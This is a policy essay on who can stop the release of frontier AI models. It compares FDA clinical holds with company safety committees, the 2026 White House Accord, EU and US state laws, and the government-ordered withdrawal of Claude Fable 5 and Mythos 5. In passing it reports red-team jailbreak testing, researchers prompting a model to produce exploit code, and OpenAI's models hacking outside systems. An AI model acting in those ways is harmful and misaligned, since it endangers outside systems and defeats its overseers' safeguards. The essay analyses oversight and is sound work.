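This pattern has other explanations. Deaths are more alarming than a disappointing survival curve, and Pfizer also had lawsuits and its reputation to consider. Government sponsors have stopped trials when their committees were split, which suggests that a sponsor with no product to sell needs less pressure. The FDA rarely knows the interim results, so it cannot intervene every time a sponsor makes a bad choice.

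The threat of a hold probably matters most when a company has the strongest reason to ignore safety advice, and those are also the cases that matter most in AI. Anyone who cites monitoring committees as proof that advice is enough should therefore include the hold, the ethics board and the approval decision in the comparison.

### Who can say no inside an AI company

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a clinical hold is the power of its Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder reported in 2024 that senior managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee.

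The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorney general has taken an interest in preserving this veto. But the committee's members are directors who cannot test models themselves and have to rely on what managers and evaluators tell them.

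That dependence can matter. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The right that Transluce negotiated, to take its concerns directly to the committee, is useful because the committee can't act on a warning that never reaches it.

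The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors, so they can change who runs the company, but they don't vote on individual models. They could eventually replace a board that kept overruling evaluators, though probably not in time to stop a disputed release.

Most other developers have said even less about who can stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

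These scores measure companies' written policies, not their conduct, and a firm with a vague policy may still have a cautious chief executive. But an evaluator needs to know whom to persuade. If the policy doesn't name anyone who can stop a release, managers can pass an objection among themselves until the model is on sale.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

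1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

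Several of these companies had already promised outside testing in voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. The third layer calls for an outsider to assess the company's controls, and the fourth lets evaluators bypass the managers responsible for a release. But the evaluator judges whether the controls work, and a company with working controls could still release a model that an evaluator considered too dangerous. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also names no penalty and creates no new legal duty.

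Whether the one-page document the companies signed changes anything will depend on details it was too short to settle, such as how much access the evaluator gets and who chooses it. Basu reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The document allows that laws might follow, but a Senate bill on mandatory reviews failed to advance on the day of the signing, leaving the companies' promise without a statute behind it.

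### What the laws in Europe, California and New York allow

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to granting a general power to stop a model. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

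Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the law. Its safety chapter asks them to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Companies that sign the code also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, so an outside evaluator's finding has a defined path to an official who can act on it.

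The EU doesn't approve models in advance, so a developer can release one and wait to see whether the Commission objects. The Commission's power to enforce the Act against these developers began only in August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. It is too early to know how readily the Commission will use that power against an American company, particularly if the US government objects.

The two main American state laws rely on publication and fines.

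| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Outside evaluators | Expected under the code of practice, with exceptions | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used them | Not required |
| Power over a release | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None |
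| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

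California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine those that don't. Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation remains unclear. But if a company's framework promised to delay any release its evaluator objected to, a breach would be easy to prove. SB 53 could therefore turn a voluntary hold into a legal duty without new legislation.

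The law's weakness is its fine, since $1 million is trivial beside the income from a frontier model. A company could also remove the promise from its framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change, which would at least warn the public that the company no longer intended to wait.

State laws may not last in their present form. An executive order of December 2025 directed federal officials to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* identifies California's as among the likely targets. Overriding a state law would still take Congress or the courts, because an executive order cannot do it alone.

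### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already used a law written for other purposes to force a developer to withdraw a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

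Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but they had never used one this broadly.

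Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order's legal basis was uncertain. The department relied on its authority over emerging technologies and on rules meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign national. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

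On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. The order worked much like a clinical hold, but far fewer rules governed it.

| | FDA clinical hold | Commerce Department's order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Public regulations list them | The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic |
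| Before the order | The FDA tries to settle the matter, unless patients face immediate and serious risk | Anthropic had received only verbal evidence |
| Explanation | A brief reason at once and a written one within 30 days | No public explanation when the order took effect |
| How it ends | The sponsor answers the objections and the FDA replies within 30 days | No published conditions; the department withdrew the order after 18 days |
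| Challenge | An appeal within the FDA | A customer's lawsuit |

An urgent threat to national security might justify acting within hours, and the FDA can also act by telephone. But after the FDA acts, it has duties that the Commerce Department did not have.

### What evaluators had to do with it

Evaluators' findings seem to have played little part in the decision to withdraw the models. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

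The order came after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers.

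This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a strong incentive to downplay the finding. Officials may also have known things they couldn't publish. But the case shows how a binding decision can bypass evaluators. A single report from another company outweighed weeks of organised testing, and nobody had to explain publicly why.

Evaluators had more influence on the decision to restore the models. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests, and found it stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed both were extraordinarily strong, which makes the original order harder to understand.

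The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had "approved" the new safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. His formal reason for withdrawing the order was a new assessment of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The tests probably helped to reassure officials, but no published rule defined a passing result.

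### A licence without a licensing law

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on frontier models and said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) observed that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but created a government benchmark that such a regulator would need. Another article in Just Security argued that officials would need an existing or new statute to require licences lawfully. The Commerce Department then relied on an existing statute, which may or may not have applied.

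On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request, and shared the list of partners with the government. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. OpenAI had agreed to this voluntarily, but a competitor had just lost its two best models overnight.

Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing, because the government was deciding which models could be sold and who could use them first. The complaint also came from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory preapproval. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies'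 releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The critics have the stronger argument, because a request from an official who can switch off a product is hard to refuse, whatever the official calls it. But "licensing" makes the system sound more orderly than it is. A real licence has published conditions, while the administration reportedly finished its framework in August and kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it. Access matters because evaluators need to read the standard to test a model against it.

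### Legitimacy and political misuse

The events of June weaken the usual case for giving government a veto. Public officials have a better claim than a private evaluator to decide what risks the public should bear, because voters can remove them and courts can overrule them. That claim depends on people knowing what the officials decided and why. Anthropic said in June that it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

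Secret powers are also easy to misuse. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a company's release to help a competitor in which the president has invested. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a company's income could demand changes to what a model is allowed to say.

Some people suspected that politics had influenced the order to Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Pentagon since February. Nobody has shown that it did, and Conner accepts that a different administration might legitimately have taken the same step. Still, a public explanation of the threat would have made the suspicion much easier to test.

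A private veto avoids much of this danger. A private evaluator has no elections to win, and the US constitution's protection of free speech restrains the government, not private parties to a contract. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but still advises building free speech protections into any licensing system. The developer or one of its rivals can still put pressure on a private evaluator.

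Conner's proposed limits on the government would do more to prevent abuse than moving the veto elsewhere. Congress would give the president only a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of that power, companies could challenge a restriction in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

### Finding people who can judge

Governments have struggled to find enough experts. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and that private owners control almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that officials had hired too few specialists before they began restricting models. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system" (Politico, quoted in PYMNTS).

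Private evaluators have more of the necessary skills, though not enough people either. But one body can evaluate a model and another can decide whether to stop it. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model and then make its own decision, and the FDA can bring consultants into a dispute over a hold. An American agency could work the same way if it had enough technical staff to recognise a bad evaluation.

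Hatheway would go further and fund a network of independent laboratories at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power. She also doubts that CAISI is independent enough, because it works through voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's main contact in government. A testing body that needs companies' cooperation has some of the same problems as METR, even if taxpayers fund it.

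### Across borders, and after publication

A government body's veto is strongest within its own jurisdiction. The Commission can restrict a model in the EU, but people elsewhere could still use it to attack European hospitals or banks. AISI can find a serious danger in an American model without being able to stop its release in the United States. A contract between a developer and an evaluator could apply everywhere the developer does business, but it would not bind a competitor in another country.

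The American order affected unusually many people because the company was American and the rule applied to foreign users wherever they were. People in dozens of countries lost a product because of a decision their own governments had no part in. Control of this kind could also make foreign evaluators' work harder. Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that makes its tests useful, and an American release would have one fewer independent check.

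Fable could be withdrawn in June because people used it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have achieved little. Developers lose control once the weights are public, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A recall under the EU's AI Act would have the same problem, because the Commission could punish the company but not delete every copy.

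A veto over a downloadable model is useful only if someone can use it before publication. The FDA's 30-day wait before a clinical trial begins would be a good example to follow, since it gives officials time to object without making them approve every trial. American law has no such waiting period for AI. Export controls are a poor substitute because they generally don't cover technology that is already public, so officials would have to learn of the danger and act on it before the developer uploaded the files.
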